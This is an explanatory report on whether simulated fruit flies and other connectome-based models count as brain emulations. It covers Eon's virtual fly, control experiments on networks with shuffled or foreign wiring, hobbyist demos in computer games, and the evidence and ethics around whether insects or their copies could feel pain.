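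The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation and wants stricter tests for it, would check whether the model reproduces the fly's internal dynamics, such as those of its compass, a ring of neurons whose activity shifts as the fly turns. It would not accept a wider range of behavior as sufficient. Shiu and colleagues point out that a similar integrate-and-fire model has reproduced this ring's activity, so the test may be feasible. Eon has not reported whether its walking fly has a working compass. The foundation also regards a system as a generic model unless it carries an individual's memories or synaptic weights.

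Eon's system as a whole simulates a few fly behaviours. It includes a rough candidate for an emulation of the fly's brain, and software with no counterpart in the fly translates between that brain and the world.

### What the wiring does

Andregg thought it "crazy that this worked" with only four ingredients: the connections, their weights, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a very simple model neuron. He concluded that much of the information is in the brain's architecture, and that full emulation is therefore more feasible. The best evidence for this is in the 2024 paper.

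Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights among the connections and stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons again. MN9 became active in every simulation with the real weights, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled weights. The response to sugar therefore depends on which connections have which weights.

The model also made predictions that nobody could have made from a list of connections alone. Two groups of touch neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. Researchers had linked a little-known group of taste neurons to attraction, but the model predicted that these neurons would make a fly less willing to extend its proboscis, except towards very strong sugar. Experiments on flies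 confirmed both parts.

The model missed the effect of a neuron type called Phantom, which seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so Phantom had nothing to suppress. The model also missed the role of a type called Usnea, which probably relies on neuropeptides, signals that are also a problem for worm models.

Some of the model's success comes from knowledge that isn't in the synapse map. Glutamate can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, and the modellers assumed that it always inhibits. Bitter-sensing neurons suppress feeding in real flies. In the model, they stopped doing so when the modellers kept the same map but assumed that glutamate always excites.

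### Why the video convinced few neuroscientists

The critics mostly accept the 2024 results and object to what Eon built on them. The LessWrong essay points out that NeuroMechFly's makers had already released a video of very similar behaviour produced without a connectome. It also suggests replacing the brain model with a short script that makes the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar and otherwise walk forward, which would produce much the same video. Srinivas Turaga, who leads a research group at the Janelia campus in Virginia, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. The Carboncopies Foundation adds that the virtual world may be so simple that only one action makes sense at each moment.

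Despite these objections, the connectome helps to select which behaviour happens and when, while the controllers determine what it looks like. If Eon repeated the shuffling experiment with the body attached, sugar would rarely activate MN9, so the fly would probably stand on its banana without eating. Whenever it walked, its steps would look as good as before, because they come from the controller. But three lines of script could select the same behaviours at the same times in this small world, so nobody can tell from the video whether a fly's wiring or a script is selecting them.

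The model includes estimates of neurotransmitters and connection strengths, so some of the criticism goes too far. Aran Nayebi, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, told The Verge that the group was "not even close" to capturing the full brain, and that the model shows connections but not their transmitters or strengths. The estimates are crude, since the transmitters are inferred from images and the strengths from synapse counts, but the shuffling experiment shows that the counts carry information.

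Shiu makes a much smaller claim than the announcement did. He told The Transmitter that the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg has stood by the word "uploaded", though he conceded to The Verge that the system "isn't a perfect replica" and said that uploading comes in different levels. According to the LessWrong essay, this view implies that Shiu's brain model was already a partial upload in 2024, as was every other model that uses anatomical wiring. The word "upload" would then no longer distinguish a copy of an animal from an ordinary scientific model.

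Andregg also told The Verge that he and his collaborators think the fly is "conscious in a limited sense" because it can smell, see and taste. Seeing is a poor example, because vision barely affects what this fly does. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, objected to the phrase "uploaded animal" because whole-brain emulation leaves out the rest of the animal.

Better data may soon fill part of the gap. Andregg wrote that Eon plans to scan a brain together with its body. A newer connectome of a male fly already includes the ventral nerve cord, which Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, says could greatly improve such simulations. He wrote in September, after hobbyists had begun connecting the new connectome to computer games, and still concluded that "we have not uploaded flies".

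Outsiders have had little chance to check Eon's system. The company released the code for the brain model, but The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that it had not released the new link between brain and body. In its March post, Eon also promised a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and uploads, but it does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. About two weeks after the announcement, another laboratory responded by releasing an experiment it had begun in December 2025, in which a worm's wiring drives a virtual fly's body.

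## A worm's wiring trained to walk a fly's body

The experiment came from Bing Brunton's laboratory at the University of Washington, which also builds models of walking flies. According to The Transmitter, Eon had approached Brunton and her colleague John Tuthill in early 2025 about a collaboration that never happened. Brunton had reviewed several grant applications for similar virtual animals and worried that people would read too much into them. Explaining the problem takes a lot of technical vocabulary, so her team built an absurd example instead. On Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape, she said the brain in such a model "could be a random matrix", and so "might as well be a worm matrix".

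In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of *C. elegans* to the virtual body of a fruit fly and trained the combination to walk. It walks much like a real fly.

### How the sphinx walks

The virtual body has 148 sensors, which measure the angles of the legs and body and how fast those angles change. The program gives each of the worm's 82 sensory neurons a random mixture of these signals. A neuron that a worm uses to smell bacteria may therefore receive the angle of a fly's leg joint.

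The signals then spread through a simulation of all 302 neurons. The modellers set the strength and sign of each connection from its synapse count and transmitter, much as Shiu and colleagues had done for the fly, but let each neuron's activity vary continuously instead of in spikes. A separate artificial neural network, the decoder, takes the activity of the worm's motor neurons, compresses it into 16 numbers and converts those into twisting forces for the 42 actuators that move the fly's six legs. As the legs move, the sensor readings change and the cycle repeats.

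Training changed only the decoder. Deep reinforcement learning rewarded it when the virtual legs moved like those of real flies the team had filmed. The worm's connections and the random mixing of the sensor signals stayed fixed.

It may seem surprising that a decoder can get fly steps out of a worm's neurons, but a little trigonometry shows how it could. Suppose the activity of one neuron rises and falls with each step as sin(ωt), and another does the same a quarter of a cycle earlier, as cos(ωt). The decoder can add the two in different proportions to make a wave with any timing it needs, because

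sin(ωt + φ) = cos φ · sin(ωt) + sin φ · cos(ωt)

For a joint that should move a twelfth of a cycle ahead of the first neuron, φ is 30 degrees, and the joint's signal is 0.87 times the first signal plus 0.5 times the second. A walking fly usually swings three legs while the other three stand, so the second set of legs needs roughly the same signal with the sign reversed. Any network that repeats the stepping rhythm with a variety of delays would give the decoder the signals it needs.

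Brunton and colleagues compare this to reservoir computing, in which engineers leave a randomly connected network unchanged and train only the part that reads its activity. They expect that a random network could work just as well as the worm's wiring.

Brunton and colleagues call the sphinx "biologically meaningless" because nothing in its neural activity corresponds to anything in either animal. Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons altogether. They attribute the regular rhythm in the simulated neurons' activity to the moving legs, whose sensors drive the network. The worm's wiring and the fly's body may each be reasonably accurate, but the connections between them are arbitrary, which the team considers enough to make the whole model meaningless. They also deny that it is a brain emulation, since an emulation would have to preserve the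 biological meaning of its parts.

The sphinx differs from Eon's fly in more than its brain. In the sphinx, the signals for every leg movement pass through the worm's neurons, whereas Eon's brain model only selects behaviours. The experiment therefore supports the complaint that we can infer little about a brain from realistic steps, but it doesn't test whether Eon's wiring selects the right behaviour.

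### What the reviewers wanted

The journal eLife published the paper on 17 August 2026 with three reviews. The editors judged the work valuable and the evidence for its basic claim solid, but asked for more analysis and a fuller description of the methods. Brunton and colleagues do not appear to have revised it since.

All three reviewers of *The digital sphinx* accepted that a model can walk realistically without being a realistic model of an animal. One objected that the team had claimed that a random network would work equally well but had not tried one. The reviewer suggested shuffling the worm's connections, or replacing them with a random network or some other simple system. Without such a control, the sphinx shows only that one wrong network can make a fly's body walk, which is weaker than showing that almost any network can.

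Another reviewer pointed out that worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so their wiring may contain circuits that are good at producing rhythms. The third went further, doubting that the sphinx is meaningless. Flies probably walk with the help of central pattern generators, circuits that can produce a rhythm on their own. If the worm's network produces its own rhythm too, the decoder may be doing a similar job to the fly circuits that connect these generators to the muscles. The team's explanation, that the leg sensors drive the rhythm, makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Cutting off the sensor signals and checking whether the worm's neurons keep cycling would help show whether the network produces the rhythm itself.

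Walking may also be too easy a test. The first reviewer noted that nobody had measured how hard it is to imitate a stretch of steps, and the third suspected that a worm's wiring would do worse at navigating by sight or keeping track of a heading.

The third reviewer then asked how the team would have known that their model was useless if they had put a fly's brain in it and connected the sensors correctly. A worm's brain obviously doesn't belong in a fly, but a model with a fly's brain and an equally arbitrary decoder would look sensible. The second reviewer wondered whether a meaningful model might use only a few of its neurons, whereas the sphinx uses many. Using few neurons seems an unreliable sign of a meaningful model, since Brunton doubts that animals keep neurons they don't need.

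Modellers can defend reinforcement learning as a stand-in for the way animals' nervous systems adjust themselves during development, and the first reviewer thought the paper should acknowledge this. But the defence works best when the training adjusts something the animal has. The sphinx's decoder has no obvious counterpart in a worm, and nobody has looked for one in a fly.

Brunton's group has built a more informative model. As she told Carroll, they simulated about 4,000 neurons from the part of the fly's ventral nerve cord that controls the front legs, without using machine learning. The network produced a rhythm that would swing a leg back and forth. They then removed neurons one at a time for as long as the rhythm continued, and ended up with three, two excitatory and one inhibitory. The model also predicted that activating a certain neuron that descends from the brain would make a leg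 tap. The team activated this previously unstudied neuron with light in a headless fly, and the leg tapped. They had not yet tested the three-neuron circuit in living flies, so Brunton still called it a guess, but an experiment could prove it wrong. Nobody could derive a similar prediction about flies from the sphinx, because none of its neurons represents a neuron in a fly.

### Rewired flies

In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), Jin, Zhu and colleagues at Tsinghua University ran the control that the reviewers asked for, but on a different model. They used the wiring of a fly's brain to drive a virtual fly. They compared it with a completely random network of the same size, an ordinary artificial neural network, and a shuffled version of the wiring in which every neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections. All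 four learned first by copying an existing controller and then by reinforcement learning. The table gives the error in the fly's orientation, in degrees. In the harder task, the fly had to turn more than one full circle per second.

| Network | Walking straight at 2 cm/s | Turning fast at 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fly's wiring | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Shuffled wiring | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Ordinary artificial network | 6.8 | 13.9 |
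| Random wiring | 12.1 | 125.4 |

Even the random network kept the fly roughly on course in the easy task, as Brunton's argument would predict. It failed completely on the hard task, so the reviewers were right that the choice of task matters. The fly's wiring did best throughout. The comparison is slightly unfair because the fly's wiring included synapse counts and signs, while the shuffled and random networks had connections of equal strength. But the fly's wiring still beat the others when the team removed this information.

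The result shows that the fly's wiring helps a network learn to control a fly's body, but not that the network controls the body as a fly does. The program compresses everything the virtual fly senses into 32 numbers and sends them all to every sensory neuron, whether that neuron serves smell, sight or touch. It learns separate settings for each neuron, and it reads the leg commands straight from the brain's output neurons, without a nerve cord. It also treats glutamate as excitatory, the assumption that spoiled the response to bitter tastes in Shiu's model. Jin and colleagues' fly can apparently walk better than the models it was compared with even if many of its synapses have the wrong sign.

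A study of the fly's compass suggests looking for the difference in the networks' internal states. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, trained networks with the wiring of this circuit to remember which way a fly was facing, then plotted the activity of the compass neurons for every heading. With the real wiring, the points formed a nearly round ring, so a small turn of the fly corresponded to a small step around the ring. Networks with thoroughly shuffled wiring also learned to hold a heading, but their points formed a distorted loop whose radius varied about three times as much. A test of behaviour alone could have passed both kinds of network, but their internal states were different. This partly answers the third reviewer's question about how to recognise a bad model that looks plausible.

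The real wiring's advantage was less clear when the shuffling kept each neuron's number of connections the same. In an earlier experiment by Yad, the real compass retained headings better than 24 of 30 networks rewired this way, which was too few to establish a difference.

Even the networks with the round ring were far more sensitive to small changes than a living compass is likely to be. Their error rose from around 1 degree to between 10 and 28 degrees when Yad and Nabila changed all the connection strengths by 1 percent. When they moved the trained settings to the wiring of another fly, the network did little better than guessing. The settings failed even on a map of the same fly that included more of its weak connections. Training had found values that worked with one map, and there is no reason to think the living fly used the same ones.

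### When wiring and output are enough

Even if a model has the right wiring and produces the right output, the activity of its neurons may still differ from the animal's, because a connectome leaves out the properties of individual cells. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, worked out when this happens. They used a "teacher" network to represent the animal and a "student" network, with identical wiring but different cell properties, to represent the model. They trained the student to reproduce the teacher's output. They could then check whether the activity of the student's other neurons also matched the teacher's, which they could not have done with an animal whose neurons were only partly recorded.

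The preprint *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* reports that matching the task was often not enough to determine a student's internal activity. Many students performed the task with different activity, but recordings from a small number of the teacher's neurons could remove the ambiguity.

An example shows why recording a few neurons can reveal the activity of others. Neurons A and B both excite a motor neuron, and the task requires a combined input of 10. In the animal, A supplies 8 and B supplies 2, but a student could produce the same movement with 3 from A and 7 from B. Once a recording from the animal shows that A supplies 8, B must supply 2, so nobody needs to record B.

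The number of neurons that must be recorded depends much more on how many independent patterns the network's activity contains than on how many neurons it has. If thousands of neurons mostly rise and fall together, recording a few is enough to infer what the others are doing. This is encouraging for emulating a fly's brain, since recording every neuron is still impossible. But it assumes that the wiring map is correct and that signals travel along the mapped connections. In the worm, many signals bypass the wiring, so a student network with a perfect map might still be unable to match its teacher.

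Wiring and a task are sometimes enough, and the visual model that Eon borrowed is the best example. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, trained a network with the wiring of the fly's motion pathways to detect motion. The model correctly predicted many features of how individual neurons in real flies respond to moving images. The wiring greatly reduced the number of values that training had to find. This training filled gaps in a circuit that detects motion in real flies, whereas the sphinx's training built a new circuit outside the wiring.

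### A virtual rat with no rat wiring

The virtual rodent, from Harvard and Google DeepMind, makes it harder to say how behaviour relates to mechanism. It contains no connectome, yet its internal activity helped predict the activity of neurons in real rats.

Diego Aldarondo and his colleagues recorded the movements of rats and trained an artificial neural network to imitate them with a virtual body. The network learned to produce the forces that would make the body follow each movement (Harvard, 2024). It could also imitate movements that were not in its training data. Calculating forces from movement is called inverse dynamics, because physicists usually calculate movement from forces. Many scientists think brains solve the same problem when, for example, someone reaches for a cup.

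The team then compared the network's activity with recordings from two regions of the rat's brain involved in movement, the motor cortex and part of the striatum. They later found a bug that had dropped spikes from some of the recordings. The reanalysis in *Author Correction* (Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues, 2025) raised the number of neurons predicted from 769 to 1,095 in the motor cortex and from 732 to 1,788 in the striatum, but did not change their conclusions.

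The sphinx and the rodent were made with closely related methods. *MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that trained the sphinx, and its authors include Brunton and Abe as well as Aldarondo. Imitation training can therefore produce activity that resembles an animal's or activity that means nothing. A likely reason for the rodent's success is that any system that moves a rat's body has to deal with the same limbs, weights and forces. A brain and an artificial network may therefore end up representing similar quantities, even if they calculate them differently. That similarity would come from solving the same problem, and it would not give the network a striatum or let researchers predict what happens when a particular rat neuron dies.

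If this explanation is correct, people may have been looking for a resemblance to the fly in the wrong part of the sphinx. The worm's neurons have nothing to do with legs, but the decoder had to learn how a fly's legs move. Its 16 numbers might resemble activity somewhere in a real fly's nerve cord, but nobody knows because Brunton's team did not compare them with recordings from flies.

Catalin Mitelut would put much less weight on the original mechanism. In *A theory of neural emulators* (2024), he proposes training models on enormous recordings of neural activity and behaviour, solely to predict what comes next. He conjectures that a sufficiently accurate model would have the animal's conscious states as well as its behaviour, even if no one understood how either arises. The sphinx is not a counterexample, because it never learned from a fly's neural activity. Despite their name, Mitelut's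 emulators need not be emulations in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, since they may produce the right states by a different mechanism.

Mitelut's main evidence is that surgeons can cause experiences, such as an emotion or an image, by electrically stimulating the brains of awake patients. This shows that a conscious state can begin without its usual cause. But the electricity acts on a living brain, which presumably contributes most to producing the experience, so these cases don't show whether a conscious state needs the brain. Functionalists and biological naturalists disagree about whether it does.

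### Crabs that differ inside

So far, this report has treated the original animal as a fixed standard from which the models differ. Healthy animals of the same species also differ from each other, even in circuits that do the same job.

The best-studied case is a small group of neurons that controls the rhythmic movements of a crab's stomach. Brunton told Carroll that neuroscientists sometimes joke that it is the only neural circuit they understand. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated such a circuit with many combinations of connection strengths and cell properties, and found that very different combinations produced nearly the same rhythm. The simulations alone could not show that real crabs differ in this way, but later measurements found that they do. *Quantitative prediction of intracellular dynamics and synaptic currents* describes substantial variation between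 specimens in connection strengths and cell properties as a major obstacle to modelling such circuits.

This same degeneracy kept worm researchers from choosing between models of reversing. Those models were rival theories about one animal, whereas several of the alternatives in the crabs actually exist.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that one neuron's effect on the next equals the strength of the synapse multiplied by the sensitivity of the receiving cell, and that a crab's stomach needs an effect of 4 to digest food normally. One crab has a synapse of strength 4 and a sensitivity of 1, and another has a strength of 1 and a sensitivity of 4, so both digest normally. Now a hormone adds 1 to the sensitivity of every cell. The effect rises to 4 × 2 = 8 in the first crab but only to 1 × 5 = 5 in the second. Two circuits that give the same output under ordinary conditions can therefore respond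 differently to the same hormone.

This is a problem for the strict definition of emulation. At the level of synapses and cell properties, the two crabs don't update their states by the same rule, so neither would count as an emulation of the other. It would be strange to require a computer model to resemble a crab more closely than one healthy crab resembles another. But a model of a particular crab needs that crab's values, or it will respond to the hormone as a different crab would.

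The crabs are alike again at a coarser level of description, because in both, the same kinds of neuron excite or inhibit each other in the same order. But modellers can't keep moving to coarser descriptions whenever the details fail to match. At the coarsest level, the sphinx and the fly are alike too, since both walk.

For a model to have the same mechanism as a species, it is reasonable to require that its parts correspond to parts of the animal, affect each other in the same ways, and take combinations of values that could occur in healthy animals. Silencing a neuron in the model should then have an effect within the range that experimenters see when they silence its counterpart in different individuals. Brunton's walking circuit can be tested this way, but the sphinx can't, because nobody can say which fly neuron to silence for comparison.

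If one crab feels something when its stomach is empty, it would be odd to deny the same feeling to the other because its synapses are weaker and its cells more sensitive. A functionalist who thinks the processing inside the brain matters to having a mind therefore has to allow some variation in that processing, though it is unclear how much. Comparing the crabs doesn't show whether a computer could fall within the permitted range, since both are made of living cells.

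Modellers also can't avoid the differences by averaging measurements from several animals. The average of the two imaginary crabs has a synapse of strength 2.5 and a sensitivity of 2.5, which gives an effect of 6.25 instead of the 4 that the stomach needs. A model built from the average of many healthy crabs might match none of them and might not work.

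## Simulated flies in computer games and the evidence for pain

Eon's virtual fly had no ventral nerve cord because its connectome covered only the brain. On 3 September 2026, the Janelia Research Campus, Google Research and their partners released MaleCNS, a free, downloadable map of one male fly's brain and nerve cord. Januszewski and Jain (2026) report in *A connectomics milestone* that it contains more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, which makes it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

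Within days, hobbyists were using it to play computer games. On 5 September, Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, showed a simulated fly in Minecraft. According to Huxiu's *全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界* (2026), events in the game serve as the fly's sensory input, and the simulated neural activity influences whether it flies, grooms or looks for food. A day later, the software engineer Alex Wormuth announced that he was training the simulated brain to play the shooting game Doom. Jessica Paquette followed with a video of Super Mario 64 in which, according to Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026), Mario jumps and repeatedly bumps into walls. Another fly appeared to play Beat Saber, a game in which players slash at blocks in time to music.

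Wormuth's version includes something like punishment. Each frame of Doom stimulates the model's sensory neurons, and software translates the resulting activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two PPL101 dopamine neurons. In living flies, these neurons help the animal learn to avoid a smell paired with an electric shock. Mineault mentions a Reddit user who thought people were torturing the virtual fly.

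Mineault says that virtual fly brains are not conscious, and he thinks most of the demonstrations are not what they seem. Most of those whose source code he could find lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained so heavily on one piece of music that it couldn't play others, and it made little use of what it saw. In some other projects, the developers trained a flexible program on top of the connectome. Such a program can produce most of the behavior whatever the wiring is, as the decoder may have done in Brunton's sphinx.

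### What the wiring does in one demonstration

*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes one of the better-documented projects, a desktop machine rather than a game. It has a webcam that serves as the fly's eyes, a simulation of all 166,700 neurons, a panel of 256 lights that shows the activity of the motor neurons, and a small walking machine. The neurons are simple integrate-and-fire units with the settings from Shiu's brain model. For every 20 milliseconds of the fly's time, the program reads the sensors, advances the brain in 200 steps and sends the results to the lights and motors. The walking machine's gyroscope readings and motor speeds then feed back into the neurons that a fly uses to sense its balance and leg position.

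The webcam picture bypasses the simulated fly's eyes, however. When the program sends brightness to the light-sensing cells, the signal dies out a couple of stages later. Like most of the worm's neurons, the neurons in those stages don't spike in a living fly, so they send no signal in a model made of spiking neurons. Cells further along stayed at 0.9 spikes per second whatever was in front of the camera. The builders therefore use ordinary image-processing software to measure movement in the picture, and inject current directly into 13,580 motion-detecting cells and 311 cells that respond to approaching objects.

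If something looms towards the camera, the 311 cells drive the Giant Fiber, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump, at 132 spikes per second. The wiring produces this response without anyone having to program it. The steering is less convincing. A fly moving straight ahead sees front-to-back motion in both eyes, but in the simulation this motion made the left steering neuron fire 26 times per second and the right one only twice, which would probably make a living fly turn. Finally, the program reduces the activity of the leg motor neurons to two numbers, the speeds of the left and right motors.

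The simulation also has a conspicuous fault. About 410 neurons in the regions that handle smell and memory start firing 400 times per second after any moderately strong stimulus and never stop. They can keep firing because model neurons of this kind don't tire.

*FlyJack* is an online blackjack game that uses the older FlyWire map, and its maker lists what is real in it and what is not. The player's total and the dealer's card set how fast certain smell neurons fire in the brain model. The synapses never change, and a trained readout turns the brain's activity into a decision to take another card or stop. The fly's gestures and reactions are handmade animations, so a slump after a loss would be evidence of the animator's choices, not of pain.

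### The evidence that insects feel pain

Even in a living animal, recoiling from harm is weak evidence of pain. Biologists call detecting and responding to damage nociception, and it can happen without any feeling. People pull a hand off a hot stove before it hurts, and a fly can still groom itself after losing its head. Researchers who want to know whether insects feel pain therefore look for behaviour that a simple reflex wouldn't explain.

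Some of the best evidence comes from bumblebees. In a 2022 experiment, Matilda Gibbons, Lars Chittka and colleagues in London let bees choose between unheated feeders and feeders heated to 55°C. The bees avoided the hot feeders when the cool ones held equally sweet sugar water, but fed more from the hot ones as the team made the cool ones less sweet. The bees recognised the feeders by colours they had learned, so the trade-off between heat and sugar must have involved the brain and not just the nerves in the feet.

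In 2024, Gibbons and colleagues reported that bees also tend their wounds. The team touched one of each bee's antennae with a 65°C probe. For the next two minutes, the bees groomed that antenna more than the other one, and more than bees touched with an unheated probe did.

A third kind of evidence is that the central nervous system can adjust an insect's response to damage. In humans, this kind of control can keep a soldier from noticing a wound until the fighting stops. Oikawa and colleagues (2023) found neurons in the brains of fly larvae that send a neuropeptide down to the nerve cord and weaken the larvae's reaction to harmful heat. A related peptide helps control pain in mammals. Khuong, Neely and colleagues (2019) amputated a leg from adult flies and found that, after the wound healed, the flies tried to escape warmth that uninjured flies mostly tolerated. The team traced this to a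 lasting loss of inhibition in the ventral nerve cord.

Gibbons, Chittka, Jonathan Birch and others reviewed the evidence for pain in insects in 2022, using eight criteria that Birch had helped to develop for crabs and octopuses. Adult flies and mosquitoes met six of them, which the reviewers counted as strong evidence for pain. Meeting six of the eight doesn't mean there is a 75 percent chance that flies feel pain, because the criteria overlap and a sceptic can accept that flies meet all six and still deny that they feel anything.

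The biologist Shelley Adamo, one such sceptic, points out that robots can produce similar behaviour, and that natural selection keeps insect brains small and their energy use low, so they may have no capacity to spare for feelings. Older observations also count against insect pain. Eisemann and colleagues (1984) described insects that kept putting their full weight on crushed feet, and a locust that went on eating while a mantis ate it. They also wrote that insects do not protect injured body parts, which the experiment on bees' antennae now contradicts. But bees have several times as many neurons as flies, so findings in bees may not apply to flies.

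The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which many scientists and philosophers have signed since 2024, claims only a "realistic possibility" that insects have conscious experience. That seems about right for flies. If flies feel nothing, even a perfect copy of one would feel nothing.

### Why a copy's recoil counts for less

A bee that tends a burnt antenna may be doing so because the antenna hurts. Humans and other mammals tend wounds partly for that reason, and bees may have inherited some of the same mechanisms. This argument from shared descent is weaker for insects than for dogs, because the last common ancestor of insects and mammals lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. Still, some parts have survived in both lines, such as the ion channel TRPA1, which flies and humans both use to detect harmful stimuli. Bees also did not evolve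 to groom their burns because it convinced human observers that they were in pain.

People who build software may have that aim, or may get the same result without intending it. In their 2023 essay *What Has Feelings?*, Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem. They were thinking mainly of language models, which learn from human writing and can therefore describe pain fluently whether or not they feel any. If a system has learned to reproduce the behaviour that people use as evidence of feeling, that learning is enough to explain the behaviour.

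Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, raise the same concern about language models. They estimate how likely various systems are to be conscious with Bayesian updating, a standard way of adjusting a probability to new evidence, and it shows clearly what gaming does:

new odds of feeling = old odds × P(behaviour if it feels) / P(behaviour if it doesn't)

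Suppose, with made-up numbers, that someone gives an insect a 20 percent chance of feeling pain, which is odds of 1 to 4. They also think that 80 percent of animals that feel pain would trade heat against sugar as the bees did, but only 20 percent of animals that don't. Seeing the trade-off multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which makes them 1 to 1, or 50 percent. Now suppose that a developer trains a virtual insect until it makes the same trade-off. The training would produce that behavior whether or not the insect felt anything, so both probabilities are close to 1. Their ratio is about 1, and seeing the trade-off barely changes the chance that the virtual insect feels pain.

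Gaming removes evidence of pain, but it doesn't show that the system feels nothing. Training a network to imitate rats gave the virtual rodent some activity that resembled a rat's, and training one to tend wounds might conceivably produce internal activity something like an injured bee's. People would have to examine the network's activity to find out, because the grooming would look the same either way.

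### A copy that nobody trained to recoil

The objection seems to fail when nobody has trained the copy on the behaviour. Shiu's team never rewarded their brain model for rejecting bitter tastes, but it does reject them. The escape signal in the fly rig also came from its wiring. Neither system learned from films of flies or from human writing about pain.

This is an advantage, but modellers can bring the problem back by accident. Shiu's team tuned their model to one feeding response, and its reaction to bitterness depends on what they assumed about glutamate. If researchers try several versions of a model and publish the one that recoils most like a fly, they have selected for recoiling even though they never trained the model to recoil. They could guard against this by fixing every setting before they test any behaviour related to injury.

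Even then, the copy's recoil would not be evidence of pain in the same way as the fly's. Nobody knows in advance which mechanisms a living insect has, so watching one make a trade-off or groom a wound can reveal something new about them. Modellers put the mechanisms into an emulation themselves. Once they have fixed the wiring and the equations, the computer will calculate the same recoil whether or not anything feels it, so a correct recoil mainly confirms that they copied the fly well.

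One could object that the same is true of the fly, whose neurons also follow physical laws whether or not it feels anything. That is Dennett's point about the toad: a full account of the wiring doesn't rule out an inner life. It doesn't establish one in the copy either. The case for feeling in the copy has to go through the fly, and it depends on two separate judgements:

P(copy feels) = P(fly feels) × P(copy feels, if the fly does)

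Someone who gives the fly a 30 percent chance of feeling pain, and a very good emulation a 40 percent chance of feeling whatever the fly feels, should give the emulation a 12 percent chance of feeling pain. More experiments on insects can change the 30 percent estimate. The 40 percent estimate depends mostly on whether computation can produce experience, and more realistic flinching by the emulation won't settle that.

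Shiller and colleagues point out that theories of consciousness differ on what counts as evidence. A functionalist can apply nearly all the evidence about flies to an accurate emulation of one, while a biological naturalist may apply almost none of it, even if they accept that the emulation is accurate and that nobody gamed the test.

Current models are too limited for this disagreement to matter much. To make the same trade-off as the bees, a simulated fly would need to track its hunger and remember which colour was paired with heat, but Shiu's model has neither hunger nor learning. To become more sensitive after losing a leg, it would need inhibition that weakens over days. In the fly rig, the activity that most obviously outlasts a stimulus is the runaway firing of those 410 neurons, which is a modelling error.

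### How to treat a copy that might suffer

In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg, co-author of the Whole Brain Emulation roadmap, suggested that researchers should, as a precaution, assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original animal and treat it accordingly. He thinks it is better to be needlessly kind to software than to be cruel to something that can suffer. Under this rule, an experimenter who would give a mouse a painkiller should give the emulated mouse the virtual equivalent, for example by blocking the activity that corresponds to pain.

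In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch argues that if an animal is a serious candidate for sentience, then an emulation that reproduces the brain mechanisms that made it one is a candidate too. Unlike Sandberg's rule, this ties the precaution to particular mechanisms, which helps in deciding which of the demonstrations count as emulations. A FlyJack gesture has no claim to protection just because there is fly wiring elsewhere in the program. It is also unclear what Sandberg's rule would require for the sphinx, which has no single original.

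The rule also requires very little for flies. Animal research law in Britain and the European Union protects vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses, but not insects, and laboratories kill fruit flies in enormous numbers. Someone who treats a virtual fly as people treat real flies can do almost anything to it. The rule would make much more difference for an emulated mouse.

The number of copies might change that. If a crude fly simulation has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of suffering and a million people run it, the expected number of suffering flies is 100. But the copies are nearly identical, so probably either all of them suffer or none do. People disagree about how much weight to give a very small chance of a very large harm, and a rule about treating each copy like the original doesn't settle that disagreement.

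Shiller and colleagues warn that giving unwarranted consideration to systems that aren't conscious could harm humans and animals that are. For example, if restrictions on emulated mice delayed work that could replace experiments on living mice, the precaution would harm the living mice. Sandberg's comparison between needless kindness and cruelty works best when kindness takes little effort, as when an experimenter can switch off a few simulated neurons.

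In his honours thesis, *The Moral Status of Whole Brain Emulations*, Padraic Gidney doubts that anyone can find out what we owe emulations. He argues that moral status depends on consciousness, and that neither experiments nor the main philosophical alternative can establish whether an emulation is conscious. He also thinks that the most natural way to allow for this uncertainty in moral decisions will not work. If he is right, people who run emulations will have to decide how to treat them, and waiting for better evidence won't help.

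In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, the blogger Matt Webb (2026) writes that the experiments gave him "a nagging feeling of wrongness", which he eventually put down to a lack of respect rather than the risk of suffering. He thinks the connectome is unlikely to be sentient and doesn't want the experiments to stop. But the map came from a living animal, and he thinks there is a small chance that future sentient software will descend from it. He worries about the habits people will have formed by the time someone copies a cat or a human baby. This concern applies even if Mineault is right that no virtual fly is conscious, because it is about the people playing the games.

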